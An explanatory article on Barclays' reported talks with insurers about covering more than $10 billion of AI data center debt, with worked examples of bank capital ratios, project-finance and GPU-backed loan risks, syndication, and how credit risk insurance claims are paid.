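# Barclays' plan to insure more than $10 billion of AI data center debt

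## What Barclays was reported to be planning

In October 2026 Barclays, a British bank based in London, was reported to be asking insurers whether they would be interested in covering more than $10 billion of debt that finances infrastructure for artificial intelligence. That infrastructure is mainly data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. As far as anyone outside the talks knows, Barclays had not bought any insurance, though headlines about it "turning to insurers" can give the impression of a finished deal.

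Most of what is public about the plan comes from a single Bloomberg story, *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026), which the trade publication Insurance Journal republished on 29 October. The story reported that Barclays had been assessing insurers' appetite for the risk "in recent weeks", citing people familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private. These people called the talks exploratory and said that Barclays had not made final decisions on the size and timing of any deals. A representative of the bank declined to comment.

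Claims Journal ran the same text a day later as *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026), so the two versions count as one source. The central claim still looks fairly reliable, because more than one person spoke to the reporters and Bloomberg repeated the $10 billion figure in two later stories. Less evidence supports the finer details.

### Why insuring old loans can make room for new ones

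When a borrower defaults, or fails to make a payment it owes, the lender seldom loses the whole loan because it can usually recover something from the borrower's assets, but it may lose a good part of it. Credit risk insurance passes some of that loss to an insurer. According to *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance* (Duarte and Baigorri, 2026), the bank pays premiums, and the insurer covers an agreed share of the losses on specific loans, called the insured percentage. The bank keeps the rest of the risk.

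Take an invented loan of $500 million with an insured percentage of 60%. The borrower defaults and the bank recovers $300 million, which leaves a loss of $200 million. The insurer pays $120 million of it and the bank bears $80 million. (Real policies come with conditions and waiting periods, which a later section covers.)

Duarte and Shaw reported that Barclays wanted the policy to create capacity for more lending, although protection against losses would be reason enough to buy one. How insurance could create that capacity depends on what limits a bank's lending.

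One limit is regulatory capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that a bank must hold against possible losses. The amount depends on how large and how risky the bank's loans are. Under the capital rules, a bank multiplies each loan by a percentage called a risk weight, so a £100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as £50 million. The total for everything the bank has at risk is its risk-weighted assets, or RWA.

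Regulators and investors then compare the bank's capital with that total. They watch the CET1 ratio most closely, which is Common Equity Tier 1 capital divided by risk-weighted assets. CET1 is the highest-quality kind of capital and consists mainly of ordinary shares and the profits a bank has kept. A bank that wants a 14% ratio needs £14 million of CET1 capital for a £100 million loan with a risk weight of 100%.

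Insurance can reduce the denominator of that fraction. If the rules allow Barclays to treat the insured part of a loan as a claim on a strong insurer rather than on the original borrower, the risk weight on that part can fall, which lowers the bank's risk-weighted assets. Barclays could then make new loans until its risk-weighted assets returned to their original level, while keeping the old loans on its books and raising no new capital.

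Duarte and Johnson (2026), in *Marsh Says Fed Should Ease Up on Banks That Insure AI Loans*, note that European banks have long used credit risk insurance both to reduce losses and to free up capital for more loans. However, a policy must meet a list of legal conditions before it can free up capital.

### How tight Barclays' own limits are

Barclays had enough capital to meet its requirements without the insurance when it last discussed its capital at length, on its results call of 28 July 2026. Barclays' *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records a group CET1 ratio of 14.3% on risk-weighted assets of £365 billion, or roughly £52 billion of CET1 capital. A £1 billion share buyback announced the same day would reduce the ratio to 14%, the top of the bank's target range of 13% to 14%. Barclays said it intended to stay around that level until the regulatory picture was clearer.

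The investment bank, the division that serves large companies and financial markets, has a tighter limit than the group as a whole. Coimbatore Venkatakrishnan, the chief executive, said on the call that it would operate with "a stable capital base of around GBP 200 billion, give or take". The figure must refer to risk-weighted assets, because the entire group has only about £52 billion of CET1 capital. The AI loans probably sit in that division, though nobody has confirmed this. If they do, a large new loan has to take the place of something else, and insurance would be one way to make room for it.

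Rule changes also give Barclays a reason to be careful with capital, though hardly an urgent one. Anna Cross, the finance director, told analysts to expect regulation to add between £19 billion and £26 billion to risk-weighted assets in 2027, before any growth in lending. With the capital Barclays had after the buyback, that alone would lower the capital ratio to between 13.1% and 13.3%. Profits earned in the meantime would raise it again, and Cross expected one of the bank's capital requirements to fall once the changes were in place.

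Barclays' *Q3 2026 Pillar 3 Report* (2026) put the CET1 ratio of Barclays Bank PLC, a subsidiary, at 12.4% on 30 September. That ratio is not comparable with the group's 14.3%. Duarte and Shaw did not identify which Barclays company made the loans.

Barclays may be trying to stay within a sector limit, the most a bank allows itself to have at risk in one industry, rather than to free up capital. A bank with plenty of capital can still reach its limit for data centers. Azi Larsen, a managing director at the insurance broker Marsh, told Duarte and Johnson that American banks see value in credit risk insurance even though it does not reduce the capital they must hold. They use it to cap their exposure to particular borrowers or industries.

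Some markets where Barclays works show signs of this kind of pressure. Andrew Ashman, who heads the bank's loan-arranging team in Asia and the Pacific, said in an interview that banks in the region were reporting very high exposure to data centers. He said they would probably favor borrowers they already knew or deals that paid more. The interview appeared in الاقتصادية's *باركليز* (2026), an Arabic-language article from early September. The article also cited Bloomberg figures showing a record $15 billion of data center loans in the region since the start of the year, 27% more than in the same period of 2025. Ashman was describing the region's banks generally, and his remarks do not show that Barclays had reached a limit of its own.

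Duarte and Shaw mention regulatory capital in a general sentence about why banks share risk with insurers and investors. When they discuss Barclays specifically, they refer only to "capacity for more lending", which could mean room under the capital rules, room under a sector limit, or both.

### Which loans, and how much cover

The story does not identify the borrowers, data centers or countries involved, or give the dates when the loans were made or fall due. It refers to them variously as "debt", "loans" and "facilities". A facility is an agreement that lets a borrower draw money up to a set amount, often in stages, so it is unclear whether Barclays has already paid out the full $10 billion or has only promised some of it.

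The only clue to who the borrowers are is a reference to the soaring funding needs of hyperscalers. *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, by the international law firm White & Case, defines hyperscalers as technology companies that operate huge cloud computing and data center facilities. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta are the usual examples. But the borrower on a loan that serves a hyperscaler's needs is often a separate company that owns a single data center and rents it out. The risk to the bank is then quite different, as the next section explains.

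Venkatakrishnan's remarks in July do not settle the matter either. When an analyst asked about AI spending, the chief executive replied that Barclays had played "a prominent role in some of the very large debt offerings" by American hyperscalers and should continue to. Arranging a debt offering mostly means finding investors to buy the bonds, and those investors then bear the risk of default. The insurance talks concern loans on which Barclays itself would lose money in a default, and he gave no figure for those loans.

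Only one term of the proposed cover has become public. According to the copy of the story in Claims Journal, Barclays wanted insurers to take more than 50% of the credit risk on some of the AI-linked facilities. This is the most weakly sourced detail in the story, as the reporters attribute it to just one of their unnamed sources. The exact share, what Barclays wanted on the other facilities, the premium, the length of the policies and the names of the insurers are all unknown. The sources spoke of "any deals" in the plural, which would fit a set of separate policies better than one large one.

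The $10 billion is the amount of debt for which Barclays was seeking cover, and the sum insured could be much smaller. If insurers took 60% of the risk on every loan (a made-up figure), the most they could have to pay on $10 billion of principal would be $6 billion, and Barclays would still have $4 billion at risk. The $10 billion may also exclude other data center loans that Barclays is content to leave uninsured or that no insurer would want.

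Duarte and Shaw reported that the plan aims to allow new lending, but they did not say how much. Insuring $10 billion of loans would not necessarily make room for another $10 billion. The amount depends on the percentage insured and on the risk weights before and after the insurance, so a later section works through a range of cases.

The sum is large but not extraordinary for the industry. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a $30 billion deal to fund Hyperion, a single data center in Louisiana, according to White & Case. If the total debt Barclays wanted to insure is not far above $10 billion, it would be about a third of that amount. Duarte and Shaw cite a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that global spending on data centers will reach $6.7 trillion by 2030, with debt funding a growing share.

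The credit market was already nervous. In the week before the story, a measure of Meta's credit risk hit a record high after the company's plans for more capital spending revived fears that it would borrow even more. Pablo Salame, co-chief investment officer at Citadel, said the credit market was "getting jammed" because it had not found a good way to offload the risks of all this borrowing. Barclays was therefore trying to share its risk when many other lenders wanted to do the same, and some insurers had already said they were close to their limits on data centers.

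### Where the talks stood

The latest known report is from 12 November 2026, when Duarte and Johnson wrote that Barclays "has been looking" for such insurance and gave the same $10 billion figure as before. Two weeks earlier, on 30 October, Duarte and Baigorri had written that the bank "is looking for insurance", in a story about similar early talks at HSBC. The change of tense is weak evidence that anything had changed, because both are passing mentions in articles on other subjects. Neither adds anything about price, size or progress.

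By early December, there were no public reports that Barclays had bought the insurance or dropped the idea. This is weak evidence either way, because the discussions had been private from the start and Barclays could sign a policy, or several small ones, without announcing it.

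## The data center loans that banks hold

How much Barclays could lose on its AI loans, and how much an insurer would charge to share that loss, depends on who has to repay the loans and from what income. Microsoft can repay a loan from the profits of its whole business, but banks make some of their largest AI loans to companies that own a single half-built data center and have only the rent they hope to collect from it.

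### One loan from construction to refinancing

Suppose a developer plans a data center that will cost $2 billion. It sets up a new company that owns only the site, puts in $500 million and has the company borrow $1.5 billion from banks. (The figures for this site are invented.) In this arrangement, called project finance, the lenders expect to be repaid from the project's own income. If the project fails, they can take its assets, but they have only a limited claim on the developer. Most large data center projects with long-term customers still rely on project finance, according to *Data Centre Financing* (2026), a guide from the Loan Market Association, a trade body for lenders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

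The banks therefore take security over nearly everything the company has, including its shares, land, bank accounts and customer contracts. After a default they can take over the project or sell it. The LMA guide warns that restrictions on using customer contracts as security can weaken this protection, which matters because much of the site's value lies in its lease.

Developers can borrow against land before they have a tenant, but usually not on the scale of these data center loans. For example, Nexus Data Centers is building a campus in Hubbard, Texas. The investment firm Eagle Point began work in September 2025 on a loan of about $150 million against the land, according to 金融界's *Anthropic关联数据中心获13亿美元私募信贷贷款，AI基建融资再添巨型交易* (2026). Then the AI company Anthropic became the main tenant, and Google agreed to guarantee the senior debt, which has first claim on repayment. Eagle Point ended up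 lending about $1.3 billion toward a $16 billion package, as Dina (2026) reported in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*.

Our developer draws the $1.5 billion in stages as the building passes agreed milestones, so its banks have the most at risk just before the first rent arrives. At 7% interest, a one-year delay at that point adds $105 million of interest, with no rent to pay it. A long delay may also allow the tenant to cancel the lease.

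Lenders try to shift this risk to others. The builder may agree to a fixed price and completion date, or the developer may guarantee to finish the project with its own money. Either promise protects lenders only as far as the company making it can afford to keep it.

Electricity is harder to guarantee. The LMA guide calls it the most significant constraint on both building and financing data centers, because a late or undersized grid connection can make a project unviable. *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite* (Asthana, 2026) reports that lenders in Asia also now treat power as a decisive factor, along with readiness to build and the quality of tenants' commitments. The Hubbard campus will have its own gas-fired power plant, which should reduce its dependence on the grid but also exposes the lenders to the plant's risks.

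Suppose that once the site opens, the rent after running costs is $182 million a year, and the company owes the banks $105 million in interest and $30 million in principal each year. Its income is then 1.35 times its debt payments, a figure that lenders call the debt-service coverage ratio. Income could fall by about a quarter and still cover those payments. This margin gives the banks limited protection if the site has only one tenant, because the tenant will usually either pay the full rent or stop paying altogether. Repayment therefore depends largely on that tenant.

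Lenders prefer hyperscalers as tenants because these companies tend to have strong credit ratings and sign long leases. Some lenders have also begun to accept shorter contracts from "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing power for AI. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* gives CoreWeave and Fluidstack as examples and lists startups and research labs among their customers. A neocloud may depend on those customers' payments to cover its own rent.

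A stronger company can guarantee a weak tenant's rent. Nscale, a neocloud, has a 126-month lease on a site in Ward County, Texas, that should bring the owner about $1.95 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia has guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the rent for the first five years, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*. If the rent were the same every month, it would total about $930 million over those five years, and the guarantee would cover nearly all of it. The owner depends on Nscale for the rent in the remaining five and a half years.

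Google's promise at Hubbard also reassures lenders. 金融界 notes that Google has backed debt payments at several other American data centers, and that such guarantees concentrate financial risk. A bank that lends to ten sites backed by Google relies on the same guarantor for all ten loans.

If the tenant leaves, the lenders need someone else to want the building. The LMA guide says lenders worry less about inference sites, which run finished models for users, than about training sites. Inference sites are usually close to users and can switch to ordinary cloud work. Companies can train models wherever power is cheap, but a specialized training site may be hard to use for anything else, and long-term demand for it is less certain.

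The last risk is that the company can't refinance the loan, even if its tenant pays every month. Suppose the loan runs for five years, including two years of construction. Three years of principal payments reduce the balance from $1.5 billion to only $1.41 billion, which the company must repay with a new loan. If new lenders value the site at $2 billion but will lend only 60% of that, they offer $1.2 billion. The company will default unless its owners provide the remaining $210 million.

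Callanan and Seligson (2025), in *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy*, raised the possibility that credit will be scarcer when current construction loans need refinancing in three to five years. They also reported that some developers were asking to borrow more than the full cost of construction. One asked for 150% of it, arguing that the site would be worth much more once it was earning rent. With a loan of that size, the owners would have none of their own money in the project to absorb a loss. Asthana (2026), in *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing*, wrote that in Asia, competition to lend is also putting pressure on lenders' protections, and assumptions about refinancing remain unproven.

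So far, owners of completed sites have been able to refinance. CommercialSearch's *Affinius, Corscale JV Lands $975M Refi for NoVa Data Center* describes a $975 million refinancing in Northern Virginia and strong lender interest in sites with creditworthy tenants. That is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about a market in which lenders have become nervous. Nexus may be a harder test. It could replace about $15 billion of bank debt by selling high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because default is more likely, but it would first need a credit rating, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026).

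### Loans against chips and loans to whole companies

The loan in this example pays for land, a building and power equipment, while the tenant brings its own computers. Many AI operators also own the computers and take out separate loans to buy them. The chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), serve as security for those loans, along with the contracts of customers who pay to use them.

Chips lose value much faster than buildings do. A GPU lasts about seven years on average and a data center lasts for decades, according to *AI data centres put insurers' capacity and credit risk under stress test* (Recamara, 2026). Some analysts expect new generations of chips to replace GPUs even sooner. Lenders therefore make shorter loans, often of up to five years, and require borrowers to pay them down as the chips age. Even so, lenders are partly guessing at the chips' future value. Mike Arougheti,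 who runs the investment firm Ares Management, said in September that nobody had been able to explain to him how quickly the technology would lose value.

Two loans to CoreWeave show how much the customer contracts matter. In March 2026 CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan rated A3 by Moody's and A (low) by DBRS. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, called it the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating. In August CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion against computing equipment and customer contracts, but Moody's rated that loan Ba2 and Fitch BB+, both below investment grade.

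CoreWeave paid 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate for dollar loans, on the March loan and 5.5 points above it on the August loan. The difference adds $32.5 million a year in interest for each $1 billion borrowed. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) notes that the March loan had stronger contractual backing, although the August loan came with a guarantee from CoreWeave itself and a minimum coverage ratio of 1.35.

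The August loan also runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. CoreWeave can renew the contracts or find new customers when they end, but by then it will be renting out three-year-old chips at the market price. Some lenders in Asia have avoided this problem on two recent projects, where Nvidia agreed to buy all the unsold computing capacity, according to 高, in *8.2万亿美元AI盛宴背后，银行业悄然涌入亚洲GPU融资赛道*, an October 2026 article in Chinese.

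A hyperscaler that takes out a corporate loan owes the money regardless of whether a particular data center opens on time or how any one batch of chips performs. The lender's main risk is therefore that the company as a whole becomes unable to repay. That risk is low for the biggest technology companies, though it rises as they borrow more.

A corporate loan to a neocloud is much riskier. In November 2025, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and MUFG led an increase in CoreWeave's revolving credit line from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. CoreWeave can borrow from this line, repay it and borrow again. The lenders have a claim on the company as a whole, but many of its best assets already secure the chip loans. If demand for AI computing fell, CoreWeave could have trouble repaying the credit line and the chip loans at the same time.

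Some developers also borrow through a holding company that owns several project companies. The lender benefits because more than one site backs the loan. However, if the projects have their own loans, the project lenders are paid first and the holding company receives only what is left. A loan to the holding company can therefore be riskier for a bank than a loan to one of the projects, even though it looks better diversified.

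### How banks share loans, and what happens when they cannot

One bank seldom lends the whole amount for a large data center. Usually a few banks underwrite the loan, which means they promise the borrower the full sum before they have found other lenders. They then sell parts of the loan to other banks and investors, which is called syndication, and keep a smaller share. The borrower is assured of the money, and the underwriting banks earn fees but risk finding no buyers for the parts they planned to sell.

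Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) describes a deal in which four banks, SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG, had expanded the lending group to about 20 and were about to start selling the debt. If the 20 had shared the $18 billion equally, each would have held about $900 million before selling any. Mason (2026), an analyst at S&P Global, cites a smaller loan from December 2025, in which 11 lenders shared $6.92 billion for the data center operator QTS.

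These loans are far bigger than the typical data center loan. Mason estimated that lenders committed $121.91 billion to American data center properties in 2025. The average loan was $1.2 billion but the median was $40 million, so a small number of very large loans made up most of the total. Only banks with large balance sheets can underwrite loans of that size, so those banks are the most likely to be unable to offload them.

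Suppose four banks underwrite a $4 billion loan equally, and each plans to sell $800 million of its $1 billion share and keep $200 million. If buyers take only half of what the banks offer, each bank keeps $600 million, three times what it planned. At a risk weight of 100% and a target CET1 ratio of 14%, the loan ties up $84 million of each bank's capital instead of $28 million. It also uses three times as much of any limit on the bank's lending to the sector.

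Something like this seems to have happened with loans for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin that the software and cloud company Oracle is leasing. By May 2026, JPMorgan and MUFG had spent more than six months trying to distribute roughly $38 billion of construction debt for these sites, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026). Some banks had reportedly tried to sell their portions at a discount to investors outside the banking industry. This second-hand account relies on unnamed sources and does not include how much of the debt the banks still held.

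The size of the debt explains much of the difficulty. It equals almost a third of what Mason estimated lenders committed to American data centers in 2025, and all of it depends on one tenant, Oracle. A buyer that already had a large exposure to Oracle might have refused to take on more at any reasonable price. "Banks very quickly start choking," said Matthew Moniot, who helps run the credit risk sharing business at the investment firm Man Group.

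A bank can sell an unwanted loan at a discount, but it then takes a definite loss to avoid a possible one. Selling $1 billion of debt at 98 cents on the dollar costs the bank $20 million immediately. Credit risk insurance is attractive because the bank can pass on part of the risk without finding a buyer.

Asian banks were under similar pressure by September 2026, when Andrew Ashman of Barclays described their exposure to data centers as very high. Loans to the industry in Asia and the Pacific had reached about $29 billion since the start of 2025, with just over half of that in 2026. DayOne Data Centers of Singapore was in talks to double a loan to as much as $7 billion, which would be the largest debt financing for a data center in Asia. Crédit Agricole had already tried to get out of part of a loan to a Hong Kong data center, according to sources cited in Al-Eqtisadiah.

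Richard Satchwell, Barclays' head of capital markets financing in the region, went further than Ashman, saying the bank loan market could not absorb the amount the industry would probably need. He said Barclays was looking at ways for clients to raise money from long-term bond investors instead. Both men had a commercial interest in saying so, because Barclays earns fees for arranging bonds, but the Oracle loans suggest the problem was real.

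### Where Barclays appears on the record

Barclays has been publicly named as a lender or arranger in at least four data center financings from 2025 and 2026. The list of loans it wants to insure is not public, so it is not known whether any of these are included.

| Date | Borrower | Amount | Tenant | Role of Barclays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Princeton Digital Group, sites in Asia | $400 million | Several sites, tenants not named | Arranger and lender |
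| March 2026 | Princeton Digital Group | $350 million added to the same loan | Several sites, tenants not named | Lender |
| June 2026 | DataBank, Red Oak, Texas | $250 million of notes | Not named | Joint placement agent |
| June 2026 (planned) | Blackstone and QTS joint venture, New Albany, Ohio | $1.3 billion | Not named | One of several lenders |

Octus' *Data Center Developer Princeton Digital Hires Barclays, BNP, DB* reported that Barclays, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank would each arrange a third of the first loan's $400 million, or about $133 million, and keep at least $75 million. On those terms, Barclays could sell up to about $58 million of its share.

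Princeton Digital Group (2025) described the financing as a holding-company loan and at the same time announced $800 million of separate project financing for sites in Mumbai, Langfang and Tokyo. The lenders to those projects would normally be repaid before the holding company's lenders. That helps explain the proposed interest rate of 4.65 percentage points above SOFR, which is closer to the rate on CoreWeave's August loan than on its investment-grade March loan. Bloomberg Law's *Data Center Operator Princeton Seeks $400 Million Private Loan* (2025) reports that the company sought a four-year term, so it would need to repay or refinance the loan in about 2029.

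Seven banks, including Barclays, provided the extra $350 million in 2026, according to W.Media's *PDG secures USD 350 million funding* (2026). Their individual shares are not public, but an equal split would be $50 million each.

The two American deals probably left Barclays with less risk. In Texas it helped place DataBank's notes with investors, as Chowdhry reported in *DataBank Secures $1.45 Billion Across Two Financing Transactions*, and a placement agent does not normally keep the notes it sells. The money is for the campus's fourth building. An undisclosed technology company has leased the first three, according to CoStar News' *DataBank lands its biggest construction loan yet for Dallas data centers* (2026). In Ohio, CommercialSearch named Barclays' real estate lending arm among the lenders, who planned to turn the loan into commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds sold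 to investors and repaid from the borrower's mortgage payments.

The four financings total $2.3 billion. Even if Barclays had kept all of it, it would need at least $7.7 billion of other loans to reach the amount it wants to insure. Some of these may be shares in large syndicated loans. For example, Barclays was not one of the four lead banks on the New Mexico loan, but it could have been among the 16 or so others.

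Barclays may also add GPU-linked loans to its books. An October 2026 article by 高 listed it among six international banks that were assessing such loans in Asia, where private credit funds had made most of the earlier ones. The article relied on unnamed sources, and Barclays declined to comment.

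## How a credit risk insurance policy pays

If the borrower defaults on an insured data center loan, the bank still has to collect from the insurers, possibly years after they signed the policy. The amount and timing of the payment depend on terms that vary by policy.

### Buying the cover

The bank first chooses a loan to insure. It may be unable to sell the loan, or it may want to lend more to a borrower that already owes it a lot. For its *2025 Global Survey on Credit Risk Insurance* (2026), IACPM, a trade body for the people who manage banks' loan books, collected answers from 42 banks and four development banks. Among their top three reasons for buying insurance, 91% included more lending capacity within their internal credit limits, and 74% included lower capital requirements or a higher return on capital. Barclays' reported aim is therefore common. The answers also make it a little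 more plausible that Barclays is trying to stay within a sector limit, though they don't show that it is.

A broker then approaches several insurers with the loan agreement and the bank's analysis of the borrower. An insurer seldom wants all the risk on a large loan, so each offers to take part of it. If four insurers each take 15% of the loan, the insured percentage is 60%. Each insurer normally owes only its own part, so the bank has to judge whether all four, as well as the borrower, will be able to pay.

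Barclays and its insurers can start from a model policy that the Loan Market Association (LMA) published in August 2022. It covers the credit risk of a single borrower under a loan agreement and was drafted by a group that included banks, brokers, insurers and law firms (LMA, 2022). The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) called it an even-handed starting point for negotiations. Another firm, Browne Jacobson, noted that each client would still need to adapt it and that it does not replace terms that banks and insurers have already agreed. The terms Barclays agrees with its insurers could therefore be quite different from the model.

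### Why the bank keeps part of the risk

Insurers want the bank to bear part of the loss if the loan goes bad. The bank chose the borrower, receives its accounts and leads negotiations if the borrower gets into trouble. If insurers covered the whole loan, the bank would have less reason to turn away a weak borrower or spend money on recovering the debt. With 60% insured, the bank still loses 40 cents of every dollar it fails to recover. Insurers may also forbid the bank from selling or hedging the part it keeps, since doing so would remove the incentive.

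Banks in the IACPM survey had insured $192 billion of $440 billion in loans and other credit by June 2025, or about 44%. Claims Journal reported that Barclays wanted to insure more than 50% of some of its AI facilities, which is somewhat higher than that average. But the survey's figure combines many kinds of lending, so it does not show what is normal for a data center loan. No other term of Barclays' proposed cover is public.

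The bank often does not tell the borrower about the insurance. It seldom needs the borrower's consent, because it remains the lender and the loan agreement does not change. A borrower that found out might think the bank doubted its ability to repay and choose another bank to arrange its next bond sale. It might also push harder for a reduction in its debt if it thought insurers would bear most of the cost. Insurers share this concern and may require the bank to keep the policy confidential.

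The bank has to show the insurers private information about the borrower, and it needs permission to do so. Loan agreements usually list the kinds of outsiders who may see it. Permission can be harder to get for a data center loan because the most important document is often the tenant's lease, which may have its own confidentiality terms.

### From a missed payment to the final loss

In an invented example, a bank lends $400 million to a company that owns one data center. Insurers cover 60% of the loan, or $240 million, and the bank keeps the risk on the other 40%. The premium is 1% of the insured amount a year, or $2.4 million, and the policy has a waiting period of 180 days. The premium rate and waiting period are assumptions, not market quotes.

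Two years later, the borrower still owes the full $400 million. Its only tenant goes bankrupt, and the borrower misses a payment. The bank notifies the insurers, and the waiting period begins, which gives the borrower time to catch up or agree on a new plan with the bank. If it does neither, the bank sends the insurers a proof of loss, which documents what the borrower owed and did not pay.

The insurers pay 60% of $400 million, or $240 million. The bank then takes over the site and sells it, recovering $280 million, or 70% of the loan. It keeps 40% of that and passes 60% to the insurers.

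| | Insurers | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the $400 million loan at risk | $240 million | $160 million |
| Share of the $280 million recovered | $168 million | $112 million |
| Final loss | $72 million | $48 million |

The result is the same if the parties wait for the sale and then divide the loss. The loss is $400 million minus $280 million, or $120 million, of which the insurers bear 60% ($72 million) and the bank 40% ($48 million). Taking 60% of the loan and subtracting 60% of the recoveries always gives the same answer as taking 60% of the difference. (The example leaves out interest and the costs of recovery.)

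This only works if the bank and the insurers share recoveries in the same proportions as the risk. If the insurers were instead entitled to get their money back first, they would take $240 million of the $280 million recovered and lose nothing. The bank would have the $240 million claim payment plus the remaining $40 million, and would lose $120 million, the same as if it had bought no insurance. The clause on recoveries can therefore matter as much as the insured percentage.

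A weaker recovery raises both parties' losses. If the data center was half finished and nobody else wanted it, the bank might recover only 20%. The loss would then be $320 million, of which the insurers would bear $192 million and the bank $128 million.

Early payment also saves the bank money, because selling a data center can take years. If funding costs the bank 5% a year, receiving $240 million one year earlier saves it $12 million. At that rate, the 180-day waiting period costs the bank about $6 million, unless the policy also covers interest during the wait.

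Some policies pay the insured amount over time rather than all at once. After a default, the bank can usually demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, but the insurers may have agreed only to cover each payment on its original due date. Project loans often leave most of the principal to the end, so the bank could wait years for most of its money. The London insurance market's claims survey, discussed below, notes that its figures may include single instalments from a longer series of claims, so insurers pay this way at least some of the time.

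The bank had paid $4.8 million in premiums before the default, bringing its total cost to $52.8 million instead of $120 million. If the borrower had repaid the loan in full after five years, the bank would have spent $12 million on premiums and received nothing back. CoreWeave's investment-grade loan in March had a margin of 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate. At that margin, a $400 million loan earns $9 million a year over the benchmark, and the annual premium would take more than a quarter of that.

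Insurers that collect $2.4 million a year against a possible loss of $72 million break even, before expenses and investment income, if about 3.3% of such loans default each year. That is a high default rate for the ordinary corporate loans that insurers usually cover. In the IACPM survey, 46% of the insured amount was for borrowers rated around BBB, the lowest investment-grade category, and 32% was for those around BB, the category just below. A premium of 1% may therefore be too high a guess for a well-backed data center, though it could be too low for a site that depends on a neocloud.

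After the insurers pay, they also have an interest in the recovery, but the bank normally remains the lender and runs it. According to a legal opinion summarized by ITFA (2024), a trade association for trade finance firms, under English law an insurer's payment does not reduce what the bank can claim from the borrower. In the example, the bank can still pursue the borrower for the full $400 million, not just the $160 million it left uninsured. The insurers can usually also bring claims in the bank's place, a right called subrogation. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) warns that a policyholder must not unreasonably harm this right before the insurer has paid, including in what it writes to the debtor. For example, a banker who casually promised to let the borrower settle for half the debt might put the insurance claim at risk.

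### What can reduce or delay a payment

**Poor disclosure.** Insurers rely heavily on what the bank tells them before they sign. Suppose the bank knows that a site's grid connection is running a year late but leaves this out by mistake. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, what the insurers can do depends on how they would have acted had they known. If they would have refused the risk, they can cancel the policy and return the premium. If they would have charged 1.5% instead of 1%, they can reduce the claim by a third, so the payment in the example would fall from $240 million to $160 million. If the bank left it out deliberately or recklessly, they can refuse all claims and keep the premium. The parties can agree to different rules, and a bank has good reason to ask for ones that limit the insurers' rights.

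**Changes to the loan.** Data center loans often need changes because construction runs late or a tenant wants different terms. A bank may need its insurers' consent before it extends the loan or releases some of its security, because either change alters the risk they agreed to cover. If the bank is one of 20 lenders, it may have only 5% of the votes, and the others could approve a change that its insurers oppose. The policy should provide for this.

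Lenders sometimes agree to a full restructuring, with lower or later payments. Clifford Chance advises holders of trade credit insurance, a related product that covers unpaid customer bills, to find out how their insurers would respond. Insurers might pay at the start and treat later payments as recoveries, or they might insure the new obligations instead. If they insure the new obligations, the bank could wait several more years to learn whether it has a claim.

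A policy that ends before the loan does can leave the bank uninsured when most of the principal falls due. Suppose a five-year loan is insured for only four years, and the borrower makes every payment but can't refinance the balance at the end of year five. The bank then has no cover for what may be the most likely kind of default on a completed site. The same can happen if the bank extends the loan but the insurers don't extend the policy. A policy that the bank must renew each year is riskier still, because insurers are least likely to renew when the borrower looks weak.

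**Exclusions.** Bank policies often cover nonpayment from any cause outside a short list of exceptions. In 2025, 76% of the claims in the London survey were under policies that excluded losses from nuclear, biological, chemical or radioactive incidents and from the policyholder's insolvency. The insolvency exclusion matters for a half-built data center because the borrower might default if the bank failed and stopped paying out the construction loan. The insurers would not want to pay for a default that the bank had caused.

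**Missed premiums and sanctions.** Insurers can often cancel cover or reduce claims if the bank has not paid its premiums, a point Clifford Chance makes about trade credit policies. A bank can easily avoid that problem, but it has less control over sanctions. Insurers may need a government's permission before paying a claim that could involve a sanctioned person or country.

**Failure of an insurer.** Suppose one of the four insurers in the example fails before it pays. Its 15% share of the final loss is $18 million, so the bank's loss rises from $48 million to $66 million, less anything the bank recovers in the insurer's bankruptcy. A significant risk transfer (SRT), in which investors agree to take the first losses on a group of loans, carries less of this risk. Duarte and Baigorri note that those investors typically put up liquid assets in advance, whereas a bank with an insurance policy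 has only the insurer's promise. That promise is least reliable if the event that bankrupts the borrower also hurts the insurer, as a general collapse in demand for AI computing might.

A policy that gives the insurer too many ways to avoid paying won't reduce the capital the bank must hold, because the capital rules require protection the bank can rely on.

### How often insurers have paid

Insurers have a good record of paying banks' claims. But much of the evidence comes from organizations that want to promote the product, and the samples include little like a $400 million data center loan.

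The broadest recent figures are in the *Annual Trade Credit Survey* (2026) from Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The survey covers banks and other regulated financial institutions. Brokers and insurers reported 136 claims payable in 2025, worth $438.5 million. Insurers had not paid four of them, worth $88.9 million, because they were waiting for authorities to clarify sanctions. They paid another three, worth $14.3 million, late. The association's *Trade credit claims fall in volume but rise in value* (2026) attributed those late payments to processing problems rather than coverage disputes. The association's previous survey, *Annual Trade Credit Claims Survey 2025* (2025), reported that insurers honored all the claims for 2024, with minor delays.

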